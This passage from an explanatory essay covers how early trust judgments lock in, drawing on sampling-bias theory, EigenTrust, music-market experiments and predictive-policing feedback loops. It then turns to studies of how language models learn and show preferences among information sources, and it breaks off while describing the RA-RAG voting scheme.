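*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect occurs even when the learner only samples an option less, rather than avoiding it completely. In one example, a learner twice tries an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the average so far is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. An early average of +1 is then expected to shrink to about +0.17, because ten new results dilute it, while an early average of −1 is expected to shrink only to −0.67. Across all possible early results, the learners' final averages have a mean of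 −0.14, and 59% of them are negative.

If the system applies the same policy to the sources that are right 80% of the time, it gives one more check to those that failed twice and ten more to the rest. The average score is then 78%, only slightly too low. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the 40 sources that failed twice by chance, whose average score is 27%.

Careful reasoning only partly removes the bias. Denrell proves that learners who apply Bayes' rule are right on average, but that under standard assumptions most of them still end up too pessimistic if they sample more after a good start. A minority who are too optimistic by a larger amount balance them out. The bias reverses if people sample more after a bad start, so an auditor who simply averages results and gives suspicious-looking sources the most extra checks will tend to overrate sources.

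All this assumes that the system eventually learns the right answers. If it judges sources by the answers it has accepted itself, it doesn't correct undeserved trust either.

| How the system checks sources | Source with too much trust | Source with too little trust |
|---|---|---|
| Against ground truth | Later checks lower its score | No later checks, so its score stays low |
| Against the system's accepted answers | It helps to set those answers, so its score can stay high | No later checks, so its score stays low |

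Selection also makes errors in the estimation loop harder to repair. In the earlier example with three copiers, the two best sources ended up with a weight of 0. Their answers were still in the table, so starting again with more weight on them recovered the truth. If the program had stopped collecting their answers, it would have had only the copiers' lists for any new questions, and no choice of starting weights could have helped.

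Even when ground truth is available, people may be slow to withdraw trust. In an experiment reported in *Confidence Freeze* (2026), early success roughly doubled the odds that participants would lock in to a choice. Early success also reduced the effect of runs of losses on whether they switched, although that result was only just statistically significant.

### Giving up can be the best policy

A better system would weigh the effort of another check against what it might learn. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and learns only about the option they choose. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that a shop that tests two prices in the best possible way may still settle permanently on the worse one, which economists call incomplete learning.

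Suppose a reader can always use a familiar source that is right 70% of the time. A new source is equally likely to be excellent (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). The reader finds out after each question whether the answer was right, and values a correct answer to the next question 90% as much as a correct answer now.

If the new source gets its first two questions wrong, the chance that it is excellent falls to 3.8%. Consulting it once more would lower the reader's expected accuracy on that question by 18 percentage points. If the source were excellent, the reader would gain 20 points on every later question, worth 180 points today after discounting. A 3.8% chance of that gain is worth about 7 points, less than the 18 the reader would lose. The reader should go back to the familiar source and stay there, since its answers provide no evidence about the new one.

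An excellent source gets its first two questions wrong 1% of the time, so this reader gives up on at least 1% of excellent sources without making any mistake. A more patient reader, who discounts each later answer by 1% instead of 10%, loses fewer of them but should still give up after three errors at the start, which happens to one excellent source in 1,000.

It is therefore reasonable to accept some lock-in to avoid wasting time on bad sources. But this calculation includes only the benefit to one reader. When a search engine chooses sources for millions of people, another check is much more valuable because all of them can benefit, and the effort per person is small.

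Rejection may also erase knowledge the learner already has. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, Meyer and Zwiebel (2007) analyse a decision-maker who repeatedly accepts or rejects new opportunities. Each acceptance makes the information for the next decision more precise, while a single rejection resets the accumulated information to a baseline.

### Losing every connection in a network

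In a network, a source that loses one reader can still prove itself to others, unless they all share the same opinion of it. In *Reputational Learning and Network Dynamics*, Zhang and van der Schaar (2016) model a group of agents, such as banks or co-workers, who don't know each other's quality. Each link has a running cost, *c*, and brings noisy benefits that depend on the partner's quality. An agent's neighbours all see the benefits it provides and use Bayes' rule to update its reputation, which is their shared estimate of its quality. When the reputation falls to *c*, they cut their links simultaneously. The agent then produces no more information, so its reputation can't recover.

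Agents whose true quality is below *c* always lose their links eventually. An agent with a quality *q* above *c* also loses them with probability

exp(−2(μ − c)(q − c)/σ²),

where μ is the average quality in the population the agent comes from and σ is the standard deviation. The table takes μ to be one standard deviation above the cost. Its last column assumes that the neighbours forget the agent's record after excluding it, and let it back in once with its quality unchanged.

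| True quality, in standard deviations above the cost | Chance of exclusion | Chance of being excluded twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.03% |

In this example the network excludes 32% of all agents, and half of those excluded were worth keeping. The formula gives the same proportion for any values of μ, σ and *c*, because the neighbours cut an agent off when their best estimate of its quality equals the cost, and its true quality is then equally likely to be above or below the cost.

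Zhang and van der Schaar prove that good agents are just as likely to be excluded when each interaction reveals more, though the unlucky ones lose their links sooner. This faster learning can even reduce the group's total welfare, because agents consider what they gain from a link but not what their partner gains.

Letting agents return reduces the harm. In the version Zhang and van der Schaar analyse, a returning agent has a newly drawn quality, for example because it has been trained or replaced by a different agent. With the numbers above, one chance to return cuts permanent exclusion from 32% to 10%, and two chances cut it to 3%. If agents can return often enough and soon enough, faster learning increases total welfare. Websites that never improve are closer to the last column of the table. Readmission rescues most of the good ones but exposes readers to the bad ones again each time.

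### EigenTrust and the problem of newcomers

Online reputation systems face the same choice about whom to readmit and whom to try for the first time. EigenTrust is an influential design for file-sharing networks, where people download files directly from one another's computers, or peers. Some peers send fake or damaged files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes how to combine everyone's experience into one trust score for each peer.

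Each peer first rates the others by subtracting bad downloads from good ones. It then replaces negative ratings with zero and divides by the total, so that its ratings add up to 1. This normalisation prevents a cheat from gaining influence by giving its friends enormous ratings. For one peer, the results might look like this:

| Other peer | Good downloads | Bad downloads | Difference | Normalised rating |
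|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D has sent five bad files and E has no history, but both get a trust score of 0. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that their normalisation does not distinguish between these two cases.

The algorithm then gives more weight to ratings from trusted peers. Let *c*ⱼᵢ be the normalised rating that peer *j* gives peer *i*, and *t*ⱼ the current trust in peer *j*. The new trust in peer *i* is

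tᵢ = (1 − a) × Σ cⱼᵢtⱼ + a × pᵢ,

where the sum covers all peers. The last term involves a few *pre-trusted* peers, such as the network's designers, whom the system trusts from the outset. They share *p* equally, and everyone else has a *p* of 0. In each round, a fraction *a* of all trust therefore returns to the pre-trusted peers. Without this, a group of cheats who rated only one another could collect trust and never pass any on. The pre-trusted peers are anchors, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that the method suffers if one of them belongs to a group of cheats.

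The formula works like PageRank, except that the imaginary surfer jumps to a pre-trusted peer instead of a random page. For a fixed set of ratings, it always leads to the same scores, and in a simulation with 1,000 peers it reached them in fewer than ten rounds. Lock-in becomes a danger when peers then use the scores to decide where to download, because those decisions determine who gets new ratings.

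Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers. When everyone downloaded from the most trusted peer that had the file, one peer kept accumulating trust and was on course to supply almost every file it had. This was a different peer in each run, a case of path dependence. Nobody received worse files, since all the peers were honest, but a newcomer would have had almost no chance to earn a reputation.

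They therefore made the choice of peer random, with probabilities proportional to trust, and reserved a 10% chance for peers with zero trust. In their example, the peer that had been taking over then supplied only 8% of downloads, not far from an equal share of 5%. This is a simple form of exploration. Its drawback is that normalisation gives known cheats and strangers the same trust of zero, so the reserved 10% goes to both.

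In simulations with cheats who acted separately, EigenTrust kept fake files to about 10% of downloads. Roughly half of these came from honest peers' mistakes, which the simulation set at 5%. These results depend on people usually being able to recognise a fake file when they open it, whereas readers often can't recognise a false but plausible claim. Organised cheating is harder to stop. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues describe EigenTrust as very effective against three kinds of group attack, but poor against one that combines two kinds of malicious peer.

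### What happens when unpopular options stay visible

In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, the least popular songs remained available, so listeners could still play them. This makes the experiment a useful comparison with systems that drop sources altogether.

Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, with about 700 people in each of the eight separate worlds. In one, they showed the download counts but put the songs in random order, and in the other they listed the most downloaded songs first. The songs' success was more unequal in both versions than when people saw no counts, especially with the ranked list.

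Participants listened to a median of one song, according to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, so a song's success depended heavily on whether anyone tried it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and concluded that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

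This leaves room for recovery. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the choices of people who saw no counts. When the songs were in random order, the average correlation with those choices rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half, close to the 0.79 expected if people had chosen independently. When the songs were ranked, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75, and it fell in one of the eight worlds.

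Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would probably not have changed their results much, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. But they calculated both measures from running totals, which include all the early downloads and so respond slowly to changes in behaviour.

Their 2008 follow-up, the experiment from the first section that showed listeners false popularity figures, tested recovery directly. In two worlds, Salganik and Watts swapped the top song's position and download count with the bottom song's, the second song's with the second-lowest, and so on. Van de Rijt looked at the 20 pairs in which the reversal had favoured the worse song and found that the better one gained ground in every pair. Among the later participants, the original top song had 75 downloads to its rival's 74 in one world, and 99 to 58 in the other. By the end, the better song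 in most pairs had more downloads since the reversal than the worse one. In the remaining pairs, it was ahead only among the latest participants.

Van de Rijt also gives a condition for lock-in. A worse option keeps its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its current share. Suppose 15% of people would choose an option on their own, but by chance it has 95% of the choices so far. If people give equal weight to their own preference and the crowd's, 55% will choose it, so its share falls and later participants feel less pressure to follow. In a new online experiment with seven such choices and much longer sequences of participants, the option that people preferred independently ended up ahead every time.

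In these findings, the "better" option is the one most people would choose alone, so if most people find a false claim more convincing, the crowd will shift towards the falsehood. Van de Rijt limits the argument to cases where people can still easily find the unpopular option. That condition fails when a search engine moves a website to its tenth page or a program deletes the site from its list.

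Votes on a website show a different asymmetry. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments an initial vote of +1, a vote of −1 or no vote. Comments that started with +1 later received more positive votes. Those that started with −1 received more negative votes but also more positive ones, and on balance did no worse than comments given no initial vote.

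Readers corrected undeserved criticism but not undeserved praise, which is the reverse of the hot stove effect. Muchnik and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for positive votes and to the extra voting that both kinds of artificial vote attracted. Readers could correct the ratings of marked-down comments only because they still saw those comments. The inflated ratings lasted because there were no known correct ratings to check them against.

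### Learning only from the places one visits

A machine-learning system can create its own selection loop if it trains on data that its decisions helped to collect. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police wherever past records show the most crime. In the paper's simplest model, one officer patrols one of two areas each day. The software chooses the area at random, with a probability proportional to the crimes on record there, and adds a crime to the record only if the officer finds one.

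If the areas have equal crime rates, this is the Pólya urn from the discussion of links, and each area's long-run share of patrols depends on the starting records and luck. If the rates are 10% and 11%, a fair split of patrols would be 48% to 52%, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the software will eventually send every patrol to the area with the 11% rate, greatly exaggerating a real but small difference.

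Even the correct ranking can take a very long time to emerge. Suppose the safer area starts with 100 recorded crimes and the more dangerous one with 10. Ignoring chance, the more dangerous area catches up when each has about a trillion recorded crimes. Until then, the software sends most patrols to the safer area.

The software errs by comparing the number of crimes found in each area without allowing for how often police patrolled there. An area with nine times as many patrols will have about nine times as many recorded crimes, even if the true rates are equal. A system that ranks websites by how many useful facts it has found on each would make the same mistake, because it finds more on the websites it reads most. Reweighting the data to allow for the number of visits removes this distortion, as long as every area or website still gets some visits.

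Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in areas of Oakland, California, using police records as the starting point and survey-based estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. They paired the area with the most recorded crime with the runner-up in one comparison and with a randomly chosen area in another. It should have received 57% of patrols in the first and 61% in the second, but its share rose to 100% in both.

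Reports from residents help because they arrive regardless of where the police are. When reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busiest Oakland area 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57% in one case, and 66% instead of 61% in another. So a moderate amount of independent information removes most of the error. But the formula assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues point out that real reporting varies by area and type of crime, so the independent evidence can also be biased.

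## What language models learn about sources

Unlike the patrol software, which kept a visible tally of crimes for each area, a language model has no tally for the websites and books it learns from. During training, it adjusts billions of numerical parameters to get better at predicting the next piece of text, and nothing in the text marks which documents are correct. Any trust in a source is implicit in those parameters, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

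Trust could still develop, because some documents are more useful for predicting the rest. Claims about Cleopatra in an encyclopaedia reappear in textbooks, quizzes and news articles, while a joke about her usually doesn't. A model that learned more from the encyclopaedia would therefore predict other documents better.

### Two invented sources

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using invented sources whose reliability they controlled. Each source was a random six-character tag, so the model initially had no reason to favour one over another.

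The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" is a claim by the source "qwerty" that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Separate question-and-answer pairs used only the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". There were six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality.

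The researchers then trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, further in two stages. The first stage used definitions with one of two tags, together with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates when the answers described someone who had lived in the UK. The second stage used only definitions, all for new aliases. The researchers then asked the model about these aliases and scored its answers as if every new definition were correct.

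The model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases, and describe the differences as "small but significant". The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the gap came from how much it used them to answer questions. In effect, it had learned how much to trust each tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for telling them apart. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training, without being designed to, changed how much the model learned from later text.

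The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in other families of language models and in a small image-recognition network. In most of the tests, however, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

The second stage also included a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on the new tag's aliases than on the reliable tag's. This remains unexplained, since a model that simply trusted each tag according to its record should not do better with an unknown tag than with one that had always been right. When the model trained on all the data in a single stage, it did better on the reliable tag's aliases.

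Krasheninnikov and colleagues can only partly explain the main effect. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, the push from a reliable-tag definition aligned more closely with the push from the matching answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The researchers measured this alignment but could not establish its cause.

The researchers also tested whether the model stored the source of each claim. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity during a question about an alias, which tag had defined that alias. With the standard wording, the classifier failed. This failure isn't conclusive, because the classifier could detect only simple patterns, and it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. But the model may sometimes store a claim without its source. If so, unlike the exact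 Bayesian learner, it can't revise the claim when the source turns out to be unreliable.

### When a good record outweighs the evidence

In the main experiment, each tag was either always right or always wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then varied how reliable the tags were. A share α of the reliable tag's definitions fitted the answers, and the same share of the unreliable tag's definitions did not. When α was 0.5, the tags carried no information, and the model relied only on whether a definition fitted the answers. As α rose, the tags mattered more.

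At α = 0.95, the tag influenced what the model learned more than the evidence did. The model absorbed the trusted tag's wrong definitions more than the distrusted tag's correct ones. For example, the trusted tag might define "xyz" as Cleopatra when the answers in the training data described a male scientist. When asked who an alias referred to, the model was more likely to repeat a false name like this than to give the right name for an alias that the distrusted tag had defined correctly.

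The tag's record alone gives odds of 19 to 1 that a definition is right. The training data also included five answers about each of these aliases, which were enough to show that the definition was false, but the model still relied on the tag's record.

This is the experiment's closest result to lock-in, but it differs in two ways. The trusted tag was right 95% of the time, so the model was right to trust it even though some of its claims were wrong. The model also received the definitions and the answers in the same stage, so there was no early mistake for later evidence to correct. The problem may also be partly that the model was bad at connecting facts from separate documents. The result shows that trust in a reliable source can keep a model from correcting that source's individual errors, but it leaves open whether misplaced trust would last.

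A model could easily treat an unreliable source as reliable, because it has no ground truth during training. A tag looks reliable if its definitions fit the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could therefore make a bad source look consistent. Copying misleads agreement-based scoring in the same way.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model in these experiments is in effect inferring that the source is reliable, because this would explain why other training examples match what the source said. This interpretation describes the behaviour well but doesn't show how long such a hypothesis survives contrary evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used artificial data in all their experiments, and they list replication with real training data as an important next step.

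### Source labels in pretraining

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The text usually comes without its web address, so the model has to infer the source from the style and content. Several groups have tested the effect of adding a source label.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. One eighth of the training text was useful, with each person's facts appearing 100 times. The other seven eighths was junk, describing people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. Adding the junk reduced the useful knowledge a model could store per parameter, to as little as a twentieth of the amount without it.

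The researchers then put the same special symbol at the start of every useful biography, like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia article. The loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. When each useful fact appeared 300 times instead of 100, the symbol eliminated the loss. The model learned to prioritize the marked text without being told what the symbol meant, because the facts there kept recurring.

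Usefulness meant something different in the tag experiment. All the biographies were fictional, so the junk was no less true than the useful text, only repeated less often. A model could presumably learn to give the same priority to a website that often repeated the same falsehoods.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used real web pages instead of invented biographies. They put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way needed a third less text to reach the same average test score as one trained without the names.

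Much of this gain may have nothing to do with trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the average score stayed the same, so the gain didn't depend on the names themselves. Labels that described a document's topic worked almost as well. The researchers suggest two explanations, which their experiments don't separate: the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or it may simply organise its knowledge better when labels show which documents belong together.

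The labels did affect the answers, though. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no website name, 60.9% when the question followed "www.factmonster.com", a trivia site, and 53.6% when it followed "boards.4chan.org", a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" also improved results. A name with no track record can therefore raise accuracy by resembling the names of informative websites. The model may be imitating the kind of text found on such sites, which is different from treating their claims as true.

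Later work has refined these findings. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses let a model match the usual results with 60 billion tokens (word fragments) instead of 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels can help too, if they are detailed enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also make a model worse at inferring a document's type from a short extract. These results concern general ability and the speed of learning, so they don't show that a model would accept a false claim because of its label.

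### Which kinds of source models favour

Researchers can measure a trained model's *source preference*, its tendency to side with one kind of source when two conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured it in 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, so that the models could not already know the answers. They changed one fact at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Two tables might give different nationalities for the same person, and the model had to choose between them.

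The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals and social media accounts. Their measure compares the model's answers with and without these attributions. If table A comes from source *x* and table B from source *y*, the preference for *x* is

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to table A's answer. If this rises from 55% to 70% when the sources appear, SP is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any tendency to choose answer A for other reasons. The researchers also presented each pair in both orders, because models can favour an answer for its position.

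All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

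These preferences may be reasonable on average, but none of the invented sources had a record of being right. Nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct either, so the best response was to say that the question had no answer. When Schuster and colleagues offered that option, most models still chose one of the conflicting answers most of the time.

### Repetition counts for more than the number of sources

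Schuster and colleagues next set the most trusted kind of source, a government agency, against the least trusted, social media accounts. The agency supported one answer, and the accounts supported the other in three arrangements. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the models' preferences, compared with one account and one table on the social media side.

| Support for the social media answer | Different accounts | Copies of the table | Average shift in percentage points |
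|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |

Showing one account's table twice reversed the preference for the government in all 13 models, although the repetition added no evidence. Attributing the second copy to a different account added less than four points. Listing two accounts above a single table moved the models only slightly, and they still sided with the government.

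The models therefore make two mistakes. They count a repeated text almost as if it were a second independent source, and they give little weight to an actual second source when its support doesn't add more text. An employer list that three websites have copied would gain credibility from the first mistake, because a retrieval system could give the model all three copies. People make a similar error, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, when a statement seems more accurate to them because they have heard it before.

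Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases they did not restore the original ranking.

They had more success with further training. They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and kept one, the teacher, unchanged. They trained the other, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. Let *T* be the teacher's answer probabilities when each table appears once, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the student's probabilities without and with a repeated table. The training minimises

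0.2 × D(T, S₁) + 0.8 × D(T, S₂),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences. The second penalises any change that repetition causes.

The researchers trained the student on newspapers and individuals and tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. They also instructed it to consider credibility. When a claim without a source was repeated against a government claim, the shift fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government claim fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original value. When the repeated claim came from a social media account instead, the shift fell by 78.3%.

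This method corrects double counting but not misplaced trust, because the student copies the teacher's preferences, justified or not. It may also make the model less responsive to real agreement, since with this method the effect of two accounts with separate tables was closer to that of two accounts above one table. Schuster and colleagues tested it on one small model with neat, identical tables, so they don't know whether it works in real retrieval systems, where copies often differ in wording.

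### Familiar names

Models absorb the reputations of real sources from their training text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models on news outlets, scientific journals and conferences, and online shops. They showed a model two items with the same meaning under different source names and asked it to choose one. Several models consistently favoured certain names, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking.

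Some preferences depended sensibly on the subject. The models chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Other preferences made less sense. One small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. Some models also reacted differently to a source's age when the prompt gave the year it was founded instead of how many years ago that was.

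Khan and colleagues tested this on real articles, using 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. The models chose one of three articles, and most favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose, so part of their apparent preference for certain political content is a preference for certain outlets' names.

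Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist content. It seems easier to get a model to look for something specific than to ignore a name. In a separate shopping task, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to focus on price, up from 48.4%.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to find out. Khan and colleagues found that models' stated rankings often differed from their choices. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 combinations of model and source type. In 38 of them, the model's stated preference was significant and opposite to its behaviour.

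The origin of these preferences is still unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite a high count, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. Later training also affects the preferences, because two models built on the same base model had markedly different ones.

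### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are better at judging claims, but the evidence on how they judge sources is less encouraging. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a real news website gave a different figure, and measured how much the model changed its answer. The 132 websites varied in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a score that combines several published ratings.

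A model should change its answer more when a claim comes from a more reliable website. Given the same question and the same claim, the models did so only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A website's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. GPT-5 was the best of the 13 models at changing its answer more for claims that brought it closer to the truth, but it was no better than average at weighing sources. Larger and newer models were generally better at responding to claims in this way, but not at weighing sources.

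Part of the problem is that much of what models learn about sources doesn't affect their answers. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each website before answering, the ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. Rating the source first also made the models' answers depend more on reliability, but the correlation between a model's own rating and how far its answer moved was still only 0.46.

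These weak effects are compatible with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, because the two experiments tested different things. Schuster and colleagues compared very different kinds of source and made the model choose between two equally plausible claims. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news websites with one another, and the model already had its own answer. A model can favour newspapers over anonymous accounts without being able to tell which newspapers are good.

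Models can also misuse a trust score stated in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt for a four-option question included a prediction from a source said to be right 25% of the time and otherwise to pick one of the three wrong options at random. Such a source is equally likely to predict any option, whatever the correct answer is, so its prediction contains no information. If the stated reliability is 0%, the prediction rules out the predicted option. Both models tested still shifted substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases.

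*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, had somewhat more positive results. Models clearly improved with some combinations of larger size, more reasoning and better post-training, though every model tested was far from perfect.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, as they searched the live web for products, hotels and scientific papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same list position. All twelve models favoured some websites and avoided others in every category. Ten preferred Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

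These preferences often outweighed quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. The typical model selected the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred website and the better one came from a website the model avoided. It did so 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% when both were neutral. Swapping the website names without changing the descriptions also altered the choices, which confirms that the names themselves had an effect.

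The preferences were strongest when information was missing. If a shopper asked for a low price and the listing gave none, models sometimes reasoned that a favoured retailer was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models in that test, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the website was unrelated to the price made almost no difference, and the instruction to be unbiased in the study by Khan and colleagues had a similarly small effect.

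Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. But choosing a hotel differs from judging a fact, and none of these studies covers the most capable models of late 2026.

### The missing experiment

These studies show that training can teach a model to trust a source and that trained models treat sources unequally. They don't show whether misplaced trust would persist through extensive contrary evidence. To test that, researchers would need to train a model first on data that makes a source look reliable, then on evidence that it isn't, and measure how well the model recovers.

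The closest study is by Song and colleagues, who trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the one that better met the request. They controlled how often the better product carried a particular shop's name. They tested the models on products that met the request equally well, so an unbiased model would choose each shop half the time. They ran the experiment with invented shops and with Amazon, which the models already favoured slightly.

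| Training pairs in which the shop had the better product | Choice of the invented shop | Choice of Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| No training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | about 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The results for the invented shop show that a preference can develop even when every reward depends only on product quality. The Amazon results show that balanced evidence can remove an existing preference and contrary evidence can reverse it, which suggests that a preference need not be permanent once a model receives fair comparisons.

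But the original preference for Amazon was weak, and the share of good products was fixed within each training run. Song and colleagues never created a strong preference and then tried to reverse it. Their rewards also came from a separate judgment of how well each product met the request, so the model's opinion of a shop could not influence the evidence. They suggest that preferences could grow stronger if a model's own selections became its later training data, but they didn't test this.

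Other experiments put a source's track record in the prompt. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), Zhou and colleagues showed that models can adjust their trust in other agents based on past interactions. This tests whether a model can use such a record, not whether further training can undo trust it has already learned.

Researchers could easily extend the random-tag experiment to test for lock-in. In the first stage, one tag would be reliable and the other unreliable, as before. In the second, new questions and answers would show that the tags had swapped reliability. They could count how many examples the model needs before it learns more from the newly reliable tag than from the other, and compare that with the number needed by a model trained only on the second stage. If the first model eventually caught up, its early trust would have caused only a delay, whereas a gap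 that remained however much evidence it received would be lock-in.

A further version of the experiment could select the model's next training documents according to which sources it already trusts. In the plain reversal, the model always sees the evidence against its favoured source, but a model that helps choose its own training text might rarely see it.

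## Retrieval systems that score their sources

A language model's preferences among sources are hard to see and correct. Some designers of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems therefore give each source an explicit trust score, which helps determine which documents the model reads or how much each answer counts. The score may come from agreement between the sources, from feedback on the system's answers, or from outside the system, such as from a search ranking, and where it comes from largely determines which early errors can last.

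### RA-RAG: one vote per source

An ordinary RAG system fetches the documents that best match the question, regardless of source, so a bad source can fill the results by publishing many pages on one topic. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, designed RA-RAG, which gives each source a single vote. It searches each source separately, and a language model answers using only that source's three best matches, or replies that it doesn't know.

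A filter then checks whether the documents support the answer, and changes it to "I don't know" if they don't. This matters because models often answer from memory. When Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, received irrelevant documents for a set of trivia questions, it gave the correct answer 26% of the time and made one up 23% of the time. The filter cut these figures to 4% and 5%. Without the filter, a source with nothing relevant would get credit for what the model already knew. In a test with four bad sources that covered few questions and one good source that covered more, the filter raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%, close to the 54.1% reached using the sources' true reliabilities.

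Next, RA-RAG groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018", and takes a weighted vote. It estimates the weights beforehand with the usual truth-discovery loop, starting from equal weights, on a batch of questions without known answers. After each vote, it computes a source's agreement score *w*, which is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out the questions where it had no answer. The new weight is

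v = Nw − 1,

where *N* is the number of sources, and so the largest possible number of different answers.

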